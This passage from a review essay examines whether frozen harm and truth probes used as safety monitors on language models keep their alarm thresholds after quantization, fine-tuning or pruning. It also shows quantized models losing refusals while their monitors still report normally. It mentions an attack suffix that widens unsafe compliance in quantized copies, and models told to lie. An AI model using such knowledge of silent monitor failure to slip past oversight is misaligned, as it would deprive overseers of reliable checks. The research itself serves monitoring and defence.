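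Eight of the ten monitors that failed closed came from the first group of updates, which mostly went from base to instruct models. Shire and Kim chose that group without a written rule. They chose the second group, nine updates to models that were nearly all instruction-tuned already, by a rule fixed before they saw the scores. In that group, two monitors failed closed and one failed open. The groups also differed in prompt format, so the gap between them may not come from the type of update.

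Six of the 18 cells failed at the looser 5% target, compared with eleven at the 1% target. The five cells that failed only at the 1% target had ratios between 2.1 and 3.2 there and between 1.6 and 1.8 at the 5% target, so their alarm rates had still moved at the looser target, but by less than a factor of two.

The direction of failure also depends on which activations the probe reads. Shire and Kim repeated the second group with activations from the last position of the prompt, close to where Duan reads them, and chose the layer again. This probe failed open after the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas the first probe had failed closed. An operator therefore can't assume that an update will make their monitor fail in the same direction as someone else's.

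### The mean and spread of benign scores

Most of the change in alarm rates came from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Shire and Kim tested this by taking each benign prompt's score on the old model and moving it to match the new mean and spread:

predicted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same values after it. The researchers then counted how many predicted scores reached the threshold. They recorded their expectations before computing any evaluation scores for the second group. They tested 63 cells from that group, using several layers of each model.

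The predicted change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of the 63 cells. However, the rate had barely changed in 41 of the 63, which made those cells easy to predict. In the other 22, the prediction succeeded in 17, compared with 9 for a version that allowed only the mean to change. Both the shift and the stretch in the worked example therefore occur in practice. The statistical model can explain a change only after the fact, because it needs the benign scores from the updated model.

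The choice of training data may explain why some updates move the mean so much. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on a general instruction dataset and, separately, on a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the average benign activation had moved by 29 units under general training and 51 under safety training, where a unit is the typical spread of an activation value. Along the probe's direction, it had moved by about 0.04 units under general training and 2.1 under safety training, a far larger relative difference. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 1.6 times its target after general training and 21 times after safety training.

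Even the shift from safety training was almost at right angles to the probe, with a cosine of only 0.04, but the drift was so large that 4% of it was enough to ruin the threshold. Shire and Kim interpret this to mean that safety training pushes benign prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. This is plausible, since such training teaches a model to be more cautious and the probe detects much the same distinction, but each result comes from a single training run.

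### Whether quantization should have the same effect

On that interpretation, quantization should change the alarm rate less than safety training does, because rounding does not specifically push activations along a harmfulness direction. Shire and Kim also found that small changes to a model can have little effect on the alarm rate. The last post-training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 changed it by less than a quarter. As a control, they ran identical Mistral weights on two kinds of graphics processor, which do arithmetic slightly differently, and the false-positive rate changed by less than one part in 300. But 4-bit rounding disturbs a model much more than a change of processor does.

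Quantization also doesn't change the prompt format, whereas three of the updates in the second group changed both the model's weights and the text it receives. Some of the measured failures may therefore be due to the changed text, a cause that quantization doesn't share.

However, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 more than tripled the false-positive rate, even though the two models' activations were very similar. They scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure on which 1 is a perfect match. Quantization methods aim for high overall similarity, but that is not enough to keep the false-positive rate steady at a strict threshold.

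Rounding could also change the spread of scores, at least in methods that round activations to 4 bits or fewer. If the loss of small values that Sathyanarayanan and Xu found narrowed the spread of benign scores by 10% without moving their mean, a 1% false-positive rate would fall to about 0.5% and the monitor would fail open.

### A quantized model's own verdicts

The closest evidence from quantized language models concerns a decision the model makes itself, without a probe. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, asked small Qwen3 models either to approve each of 301 shell commands automatically or to pass it to a person. They compared 16-bit models with 4-bit copies made by GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding to the nearest grid value.

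The model's score for a command is the log-probability of approving it minus the log-probability of passing it on. The model approves when the score is above zero, so it applies a fixed threshold, as a monitor does. A false approval lets a dangerous command through, so it corresponds to a missed detection, not a false alarm.

| Model | Version | AUROC | Dangerous commands approved | Safe commands approved |
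|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 0.895 | 41% | 97% |
| | Plain rounding | 0.834 | 40% | 88% |
| | GPTQ | 0.849 | 31% | 88% |
| | AWQ | 0.830 | 89% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16-bit | 0.959 | 46% | 99% |
| | Plain rounding | 0.960 | 59% | 99% |
| | GPTQ | 0.955 | 70% | 99% |
| | AWQ | 0.952 | 60% | 99% |

Hu and Ramachandran single out AWQ on the 4B model, where false approvals rose from 41% to 89% while AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.830. This is an imperfect example of a ranking that survives quantization, because a loss of 0.065 would count as a big drop in Duan's benchmark. Comparing AWQ with plain rounding gives a clearer example. The two 4-bit copies had almost the same AUROC, 0.830 for AWQ and 0.834 for plain rounding, but the AWQ copy approved 89% of dangerous commands and the plain-rounding copy approved 40%.

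The effect is clearer on the 8B model, where AUROC stayed within 0.007 of the original under all three methods but false approvals rose from 46% to between 59% and 70%. The 95% interval for the 16-bit rate ends at 54%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Quantization can also make a model approve too few safe commands. On the 1.7B model, AWQ raised AUROC from 0.783 to 0.805 and cut false approvals from 99% to 10%, but the share of safe commands that the model approved fell from 100% to 57%.

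The rates for the 4-bit models are partly reconstructed, because Hu and Ramachandran inferred each decision from the two probabilities instead of reading the model's written answer. On the 16-bit models of these three sizes, this method came within four percentage points of the real false-approval rate, an error too small to explain the changes at 8B.

It is debatable how far this applies to probes. If each answer were a single token, the difference between the two log-probabilities would be a weighted sum of the values in the model's final activation vector (after a rescaling step), much like a probe's score. But the final vector contains the drift from every layer, whereas many probes read the middle of the model. The weights also come from the model's output layer and were not fitted to separate dangerous commands from safe ones.

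The size of the effect can still help estimate how much a false-positive rate might change. If the 8B model's scores for dangerous commands follow a bell curve, a rise from 46% to between 59% and 70% implies that their mean moved by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. The same shift in a probe's benign scores would change a 1% false-positive rate to between 2.2% and 4.4% if the scores rose, or to between 0.2% and 0.4% if they fell.

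The same pattern appears outside safety monitoring, in a small speech model. *TamilEOT* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn. One 8-bit version used activation ranges fixed in advance from sample recordings. In the smaller of two model sizes, its accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points, while AUROC fell only from 0.904 to 0.899. This version had the lowest false-positive rate in the comparison, 4.9%, but was the second-worst model overall, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have chosen it. Another 8-bit version, which computed the ranges as it ran, lost almost nothing. In the larger model, fixing the ranges in advance cut AUROC from 0.922 to 0.792, so quantization can also damage the ranking.

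### Why existing probe tests could miss a common shift

No published study appears to have measured a frozen safety probe's false-positive rate at a strict threshold across bit widths. The closest measurement is from pruning, which compresses a model by deleting weights. After pruning, a frozen harm probe flagged fewer prompts. The tests that support probes surviving quantization mostly use measures that would not change if every probe score shifted by the same amount.

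Duan judges probes by AUROC, which does not test a fixed alarm threshold. The recall figures at a 1% false-positive rate don't test one either, because that measure normally resets the threshold on the scores being evaluated. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ran a similar test with probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quantization changed the average AUROC by less than half a percentage point. On the 3B model, the probes lost 3.6 points under NF4 and 2.3 at 8 bits, mostly at one of the six layers, which suggests that smaller models may be less robust. They also report only AUROC for these quantized models.

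A common shift also cancels out of both the separation Messenger measured and the difference between quantized models that Masud and Shefa used.

The independent test of welfare probes on Qwen3-4B used a fixed cut-off, but it lies between the two classes, where any false alarms added by an upward shift in scores are largely offset by fewer misses. If the two classes are equally common and their scores follow bell curves that match the exit probe's AUROC of 0.987, raising every score by 0.3 standard deviations would lower accuracy by only about 0.8 percentage points, less than the experiment could reliably detect. The test could therefore have missed a shift large enough to double the false-positive rate at a cut-off set for 1% false positives.

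All of this evidence is therefore compatible with both probes surviving quantization and their thresholds becoming unreliable. Duan's results make it unlikely that 4-bit quantization scrambles a probe's ranking of prompts, but they don't show whether it shifts the benign scores as a group by a fortieth of a standard deviation or by half of one.

### An experiment that would settle the question

In the missing experiment, a researcher would train a probe on a 16-bit model, set a threshold that 1% of several thousand benign prompts reach, and freeze both. They would then run about 10,000 new benign prompts through the 16-bit model and its 8-bit and 4-bit copies, and count how many reach the threshold in each. The mean and standard deviation of the scores would show whether any change came from a shift in all the scores or from a wider spread, and a set of harmful prompts would show the effect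 on detection.

The sample has to be large because a strict threshold depends on rare events. Gao gives the minimum number of independent benign examples needed to set a threshold that, with 95% confidence, keeps the false-positive rate below a target α:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This comes to 59 examples for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. The larger number is about twice as many benign prompts as each of Duan's test sets contains. Measuring a change takes far more prompts. With 10,000 benign prompts and a true rate of 1%, the researcher should see about 80 to 120 false alarms, so a doubling of the rate would be unmistakable.

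Researchers need to test the 16-bit model on the same new prompts, because otherwise they could blame quantization for an error that was already there. Gao's thresholds missed their targets by a factor of almost two even though the model had not changed.

If the benign mean moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations and the spread stayed the same, a 1% false-positive rate would stay between about 0.8% and 1.3%, and most operators could keep their threshold. A shift of more than a quarter of a standard deviation would roughly double or halve the rate, and operators would need to reset the threshold for each bit width. The answer may well differ between quantization methods, as Qwen3-4B's verdicts did, so the experiment should cover several. Shire and Kim have released their code and the identifiers of their test prompts, so a large part of the work would be replacing their new model with a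 quantized copy of the old one.

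## The case that a monitor can survive while the model's safety does not

Even if a frozen probe kept both its ranking and its alarm rate after quantization, the quantized model might answer harmful requests that the original refused. Some quantized models lose many of their refusals, and a harm probe would not detect this because it estimates whether a prompt is harmful, not how the model will respond.

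### Two meanings of "valid"

A monitor is valid as a detector if its alarms still separate harmful prompts from benign ones at the intended false-positive rate. It is valid as evidence of safety if its good results are a reason to believe the model behaves safely. Duan's benchmark and the other tests of frozen probes measure only detection.

A monitor and a model's refusals are separate defences, so weakening one lets the model answer more harmful requests even if the other is unchanged. Suppose an operator receives 1,000 harmful requests, a probe blocks 75% of them, and the model would refuse 95%. If the two miss requests independently, the model answers 1,000 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 12.5 requests. If quantization cuts the refusal rate to 75%, the model answers 62.5, five times as many. The probe still blocks 750 requests, so an operator who watches only the alarms sees no change. In practice the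 two defences probably miss many of the same requests, so the model would answer more than these figures in both cases.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that evaluations usually check whether a model encodes a dangerous concept or whether it refuses, and so overlook the step between encoding and refusal. In this step, which Frank calls routing, the model turns what it has recognised into a way of responding.

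Routing a recognized harmful request to a refusal could be more fragile than recognizing it. A refusal usually depends on the first few words of the reply, and the model picks the opening that scores highest. This is a decision at a fixed threshold, like the shell-command verdicts that Hu and Ramachandran measured. If rounding makes a helpful opening slightly more likely on every prompt, the model starts answering requests it had only narrowly refused, even though its internal ranking of prompts has not changed.

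### A harm probe on models that had stopped refusing

The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning rather than quantization. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained linear harm probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions of these models. The fine-tuning data was all harmless, but it often weakened refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on ordinary instructions, it began listing the steps of a heist, while the same amount of training on school maths problems left the refusal in place.

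Cao and colleagues read the activations at two positions. One is the last token of the user's request. The other comes slightly later, at the end of the fixed text that a chat template adds after the request, where the model computes the first token of its reply. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if it complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. The table gives the median share of the original separation between harmful and harmless scores that the frozen probe kept:

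| Where the probe reads | Refusals kept (54 models) | Refusals weakened (84 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Last token of the template | 0.87 | 0.38 |

Measured at the request, the frozen probe had an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At its original threshold, the probe was still at least 97.7% accurate. Its near-perfect detection was therefore no evidence that the model would refuse.

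At the end of the template, the scores of harmful requests drifted towards the harmless side, and in the models with weakened refusals the original threshold missed a median of 39% of them. AUROC never fell below 0.981 there, so this is also a case where a monitor ranks requests well but lets many harmful ones through. Some of the change comes from fine-tuning in general. A control probe for request length also lost separation at this position, keeping 72% of it in models whose refusals held and 58% in models whose refusals weakened.

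The task was easy, since the probes separated the two sets of prompts almost perfectly even before fine-tuning. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a harder test, on a model whose refusals an attacker had damaged by fine-tuning it on a few samples. The frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a baseline that used only the words of the prompt. Resetting the threshold with benign prompts raised the average accuracy over the two classes from 60% to 71%, but it did not restore the model's refusals.

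A detector that still works after quantization is useful even if the model now refuses less often. According to *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), internal harm monitors do no better than the model's own behaviour when both have the same false-alarm rate. If so, a frozen probe adds the most protection when the model has become less willing to refuse.

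### Refusals lost after quantization

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for quantized models that still write well but refuse less. The study covers six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and number format. Eleven of these are 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The rest are mostly in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. GGUF versions have names such as Q4_K_M, where the number is the nominal bit width.

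Kadadekar labelled a copy a hidden danger if its text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies met this definition:

| Model | Method | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
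| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality measure here is BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference answer. The size of the losses depends on how one counts refusals. According to the main judge model's labels, the AWQ copies changed by at most 56.8 points and the GPTQ copies by at most 51.4. On one Mistral copy, the judge's labels and a search for refusal phrases gave results 65 points apart. But when Kadadekar had a second judge model relabel 11,470 items, every case classified as a hidden danger kept that classification.

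These copies still write well, so they are a good test of whether a probe can survive quantization. Kadadekar also found that the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every AWQ and GPTQ copy. The internal contrast between harmful and harmless prompts therefore pointed almost the same way in models that had lost more than half of their refusals. This is the closest evidence that one kind of validity can survive quantization without the other, but it is not proof, because Kadadekar did not apply a frozen probe with a fixed threshold.

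Duan's benchmark also doesn't show probes surviving in a model that lost its refusals. Duan tested GPTQ on Qwen2.5-7B, and Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of that model was the only one of six that passed the safety checks. The best evidence for surviving probes and the best evidence for lost refusals therefore come from different models.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found smaller and less even losses in Qwen3-4B. A judge model decided whether each version had fulfilled 300 harmful requests and 300 requests to deceive someone:

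| Requests fulfilled | 16-bit | INT8 | AWQ (4-bit) | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Deceptive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |

With 300 prompts, the 4.3-point rise in harmful answers at INT4 could be chance, but the 11-point rise in deceptive answers probably isn't. Harmful answers rose more in another test, which used a different judge and 426 harmful prompts. The 16-bit model complied with 35.9% of those prompts and the INT4 model with 44.1%. The AWQ copy also uses 4 bits, but it fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original.

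For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, harmful fulfilment rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at INT4. That increase is hard to interpret, because a broken model can fail to refuse without giving useful help. Agnihotri and colleagues classed 42% of the INT4 replies as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% at 16 bits. In one example, a user asked for a cruel insult and the model kept repeating the word "insinuating".

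Agnihotri and colleagues also showed that an attacker can widen the gap in compliance between the two versions. They searched for a 20-token suffix that would make the INT4 model comply while the 16-bit model refused. On prompts not used in the search, the suffix increased the gap from 8.2 to 13.6 points, mostly by making the 16-bit model refuse more often. The effect is modest, but a developer who tested prompts with such a suffix only on the 16-bit model would underestimate the risk to users of the quantized one.

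### Quantized models that keep their refusals

Losses of this kind are far from universal. In Kadadekar's study, the six Q4_K_M GGUF copies use about as many bits as the AWQ and GPTQ copies, but by the judge's labels, none of their refusal rates changed by more than 2.7 points. The largest change was 2.6 points in the 8-bit GGUF copies and 16.4 points in the nominally 2-bit ones. GGUF models usually run in different software from AWQ and GPTQ models, so rounding may not explain the whole difference between the formats, but bit width alone doesn't predict the loss.

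In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Burnaev and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 66 quantized versions of four models. Safety could get worse whether developers quantized a finished model or trained it to tolerate rounding. No method was consistently best across models, bit widths and tests.

Some of the strongest counter-evidence comes from *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits (NF4), measuring how well each model recognised danger internally and how it then behaved.

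The internal measure uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a residual-stream vector makes the model more likely to produce later. Prosvirnin and colleagues applied it at the last token before the reply, took the top 100 words at every layer, and counted how many were on a fixed list of 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality. They then calculated an AUROC for how well these counts separated 313 dangerous prompts from 320 harmless ones that contained alarming vocabulary. Because they re-estimated the lens at each precision, the result shows whether the model still internally distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones, but doesn't test whether a frozen probe could still detect the difference.

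At 8 bits, this AUROC changed by at most 0.011 in any model. The table compares 16 bits with 4 bits for the four models without special safety modifications:

| Model | AUROC of danger words | Refused dangerous prompts | Gave harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 38% → 40% | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 71% → 73% | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 75% → 79% | 6.7% → 5.4% |
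| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 96% → 96% | 2.2% → 2.2% |

None of the four became less safe at 4 bits. With 313 prompts, the refusal rates have a margin of error of about five points, so the small improvements may be due to chance. A loss like those in Kadadekar's table would have been obvious. Recognition and refusal also differed in Qwen3-1.7B before any rounding. At 16 bits, its AUROC was 0.895, but it refused only 38% of the dangerous prompts.

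Pruning may weaken refusals more than quantization does. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) found quantized models safer than pruned ones, counting an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that genuine refusals dropped sharply after pruning in models that take images as well as text.

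Elluru and colleagues also compared the image encoder's internal features before and after compression, and found that quantization and pruning change activations differently. In one model, features that survived 4-bit quantization had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the originals, compared with 0.10 for those that survived the pruning of half the weights. In a second model, the values were 0.73 and 0.47. More features survived pruning than quantization, but they had often rotated, which is the change most likely to cause errors in a frozen probe. A drop in the number of prompts a probe flags on a pruned model is therefore weak evidence that the same would happen on a quantized one.

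### Internal signs of lost safety

If an internal measure could identify which copies of a model are unsafe, activations could serve as evidence of safety as well as a means of detection. The measures researchers have tried so far on models with quantized weights have not reliably identified the unsafe copies.

Prosvirnin and colleagues proposed one called safety headroom. It combines the AUROC for danger words with a second AUROC, computed in the same way from words that indicate willingness to comply:

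headroom = danger AUROC − (compliance AUROC − 0.5)

At 4 bits, headroom fell by 0.088 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.052 in Qwen3-4B and 0.044 in Qwen3-8B. Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret these falls as a safety margin shrinking before the damage shows in behaviour. They could be right, because their fixed set of prompts did not include attacks tailored to each model. But on the behaviour they measured, the falls were false warnings for all three models.

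Kadadekar's unsafe copies can be used for the opposite test, which is whether internal measures give a warning when refusals have fallen. Uncertainty about the first token of the reply, changes in the model's confidence, and the angle of the refusal direction each failed to separate the dangerous copies from the others. The fourth measure was the rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much error as the rest, which looked like a possible cause. But *Technical Report 146*, a longer account of the same measurements, gives an average ratio of 1.34 for the hidden dangers and a higher ratio, 1.50, for copies whose behaviour had not changed.

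These null results are weak evidence that no such measure exists. Only 11 of the 17 models in this part of the study were quantized, and with 11 cases a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The study could easily have missed a moderately useful predictor.

Kadadekar had more success with an index that measures changes in the wording of a model's refusals, such as whether they still begin with the same phrases. The index flagged all ten of the most worrying copies for further testing and classed 23 of the 45 quantized copies as low risk. However, Kadadekar calibrated it on those same copies. Computing the index also requires the model's replies to harmful prompts, which are enough to count the refusals directly.

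A more promising result comes from quantizing the cache of vectors, called keys and values, that a model keeps while generating text so that it doesn't have to process earlier tokens again. Operators can round this cache to save memory without changing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, did this to eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusals collapsed suddenly at low bit widths. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. According to Xu and colleagues, the collapse depends on whether the positions in the vector that carry refusal overlap with those that hold extreme values. This overlap might also matter for methods that round activations, but it is less likely to explain losses under AWQ and GPTQ, which round only weights.

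The fine-tuning experiments suggest another candidate measure, the gap between the frozen probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Across the 138 models that Cao and colleagues tested, the gap at the end of the template shrank as compliance with harmful requests rose (rank correlation −0.87). At the last token of the request, the gap was almost unrelated to compliance (0.16). Measuring it takes only one pass through the model per prompt and no generated text, so researchers could easily try it on Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies. They would need to compare the gap with its value in the original model, because AUROC stayed near 1 even in the models that had largely stopped refusing.

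## How low the precision can go

The tests in which frozen probes kept working go no lower than 4 bits. Duan found that AUROC hardly changed at 8 and 4 bits, but some people run models at 3 or 2 bits to fit them on cheaper hardware. Rounding errors are much larger at those precisions, and how much harm they do depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits.

### How errors grow as levels disappear

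An 8-bit code can take 256 values, a 4-bit code 16, a 3-bit code 8 and a 2-bit code 4. A symmetric grid leaves one value unused, so a 2-bit weight can only be −1, 0 or 1 times the step size. The table shows the five weights from the earlier example (0.84, −0.31, 0.10, 0.47 and −0.05) quantized on such grids. The last column gives the error vector's length as a share of the weight vector's length.

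| Bits | Step size | Weights after rounding | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.84, −0.31, 0.10, 0.47, −0.05 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.84, −0.36, 0.12, 0.48, 0 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.84, −0.28, 0, 0.56, 0 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84, 0, 0, 0.84, 0 | 49% |

Real weights follow the same pattern, with the error roughly doubling for each bit removed. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B to the nearest grid value. The average relative error was 1.2% at 8 bits, 2.4% at 7, 4.9% at 6, 10.0% at 5 and 21.4% at 4.

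If a probe's benign scores shifted upward by 0.1 standard deviations at 4 bits, and the shift grew in proportion to the step size, a false-positive rate of 1% would rise to 1.3% at 4 bits, 1.8% at 3 bits and 5.2% at 2 bits. An operator would notice the increase at 2 bits but might never notice the one at 4 bits.

Drift could also grow faster than the step size, because each layer passes its errors on to the next. *RDQ* (2026), which proposes a new quantization method, tracked drift through a 32-layer model. With plain rounding to 3 bits, drift grew exponentially with depth. A method that corrects for drift as it goes, also at 3 bits, kept drift low throughout the model.

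### Why block size and method matter

Giving each small block of weights its own step size, or scale, reduces errors even when no weight is unusually large. If weights follow a bell curve, the largest of 64 is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of 2,304 (the width of Gemma-2-2B) about 3.6. Sharing one scale across 2,304 weights instead of 64 therefore makes the step 1.4 times as wide, which reduces precision about as much as removing half a bit. But smaller blocks use more memory. A 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, and one for every 16 adds a whole bit, so a "2-bit" model with blocks of 16 uses 3 bits per weight.

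In some networks, block size determines whether quantization errors shrink or grow. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku and mazes by applying the same layers repeatedly. At 8 bits, the gap between the quantized network's internal state and the original's shrank with each pass, and Sudoku accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 84.1% at full precision. At 4 bits with one scale for each whole weight matrix, the gap grew and did not shrink back. At 4 bits with a separate scale for each block of weights, the gap shrank, as it had at 8 bits. A chat model doesn't reuse its layers in this way, so the difference between the two 4-bit methods is probably smaller there.

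Two methods can also have different effects when their errors are nearly the same size. Masud and Shefa quantized their panda-preferring versions of Qwen2.5-7B with HQQ and NF4, both at 4 bits with blocks of 64, and the errors differed in size by only about 4%. The probability that the models named the panda as their favourite animal was about 55% at 16 bits, 64% under HQQ and 29% under NF4. HQQ at 8 bits changed the preference very little. A result for one 4-bit method is therefore weak evidence about another, at least for a model's answers.

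### Where models break down

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, examined what happens inside a model as the precision falls. They used GPTQ with blocks of 128 on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and repeated the main tests with AWQ. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

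| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% | 24.2% |
| GSM8K | 56.8% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 1.0% |

At 4 bits, the model's internal computations were noisier but worked in much the same way. When the 4-bit model got a fact wrong, the right answer usually still ranked near the top of its predictions. At 2 bits, the right answer ranked in the thousands, and the model tended to produce common words such as "the".

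The damage at 2 bits began in the first layers. Zhou and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on facts it knew at both 16 and 4 bits, after rounding only some of its early layers to 2 bits and leaving the rest at 16. Rounding the first layer alone cut accuracy from 100% to 65%, rounding two layers cut it to 42%, and rounding six to 3%. A probe halfway through a 2-bit model would therefore read activations that had already lost much of their information.

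Zhou and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of the activations with the 50 main directions of the quantization error. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.8 at 2 bits and 0.3 at 4 bits. Two random sets of 50 directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of only about 50/4,096, or 0.012, which is about 25 times smaller than the 4-bit figure. So even at 4 bits, much of the error lies along directions the model uses heavily, although Zhou and colleagues describe that error as resembling random noise.

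*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found direct evidence of such a pattern along a safety-relevant direction. For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the activations at the start of the reply lay along the 16-bit model's refusal direction, in both the 16-bit model and a 4-bit copy. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit average was lower by 0.80 when they forced the reply to begin in a compliant way and by 1.42 when the model chose its own opening. The 95% intervals were narrow and excluded zero, so the shift recurred across prompts instead of averaging out. The effect of such a shift on an alarm rate depends on how widely benign scores are spread along the same direction. The larger shift occurred where the model's behaviour hadn't changed, so the shift did not predict behaviour.

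Refusals tend to weaken as bits are removed, although Kadadekar showed that methods already differ widely at 4 bits. In *Q-resafe* (2025), attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat succeeded more often at each step from 8 bits down to 2, with the steepest rise between 4 and 3.

The breaking point differs between models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the cache of keys and values instead of the weights, and counted how many of the harmful requests a model had originally refused it now answered:

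| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |

A model's overall refusal rate can hide these changes. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused 76.6% of the harmful requests, up from 65.3%, even though it answered 12% of those it had refused before.

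Whether a monitor still works hardly matters if the model has collapsed, because nobody would deploy the model. Masud and Shefa's 2-bit copies, for instance, answered with strings that weren't words. Whether a frozen probe still works matters more for models that remain useful at 3 or 2 bits, which better quantization methods are making possible.

### Truth probes in 4-bit and 2-bit models

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested whether quantized models still distinguish true statements from false ones in both their answers and their activations. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 4-bit copies used AWQ or GPTQ. The 2-bit copies used AQLM, in most cases with an extra training step called PV tuning. They did not test 3-bit copies.

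AQLM replaces each group of eight weights with a pattern from a learned list, rather than rounding each weight to a grid. For eight weights, AQLM and a 2-bit grid both allow 65,536 (4⁸) patterns, but AQLM's are fitted to the model. One variant (1×16) has a single list of 65,536 patterns. Another (2×8) adds together one pattern from each of two lists of 256, which leaves less freedom to fit the patterns.

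The models had to label simple statements as true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". The table gives the accuracy on plain statements, followed by the accuracy on statements containing "not":

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits (AWQ) | 2 bits (AQLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97%, 93% | 95%, 92% | 1×16: 85%, 92%; 2×8: 68%, 49% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 95%, 86% | 95%, 86% | 2×8: 77%, 53% |
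| Llama-3.1-70B | 98%, 97% | 98%, 96% | 1×16: 97%, 95% |
| Qwen2-72B | 99%, 98% | 98%, 97% | 1×16: 98%, 96% |

The 70-billion-parameter models lost almost no accuracy at 2 bits. The smaller models lost much more, and accuracy on negated statements was close to guessing in their 2×8 copies. The paper's text places this collapse in the 1×16 copy of Llama-3.1-8B, but its results table shows it in the 2×8 copy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B chose the best answer 38.6% of the time at 16 bits, about 36% at 4 bits and 31–32% at 2 bits.

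Fu and colleagues also told the models to lie. This often produced false answers, but it did so at 16 bits as well, so the result isn't evidence that quantization makes a model more deceptive.

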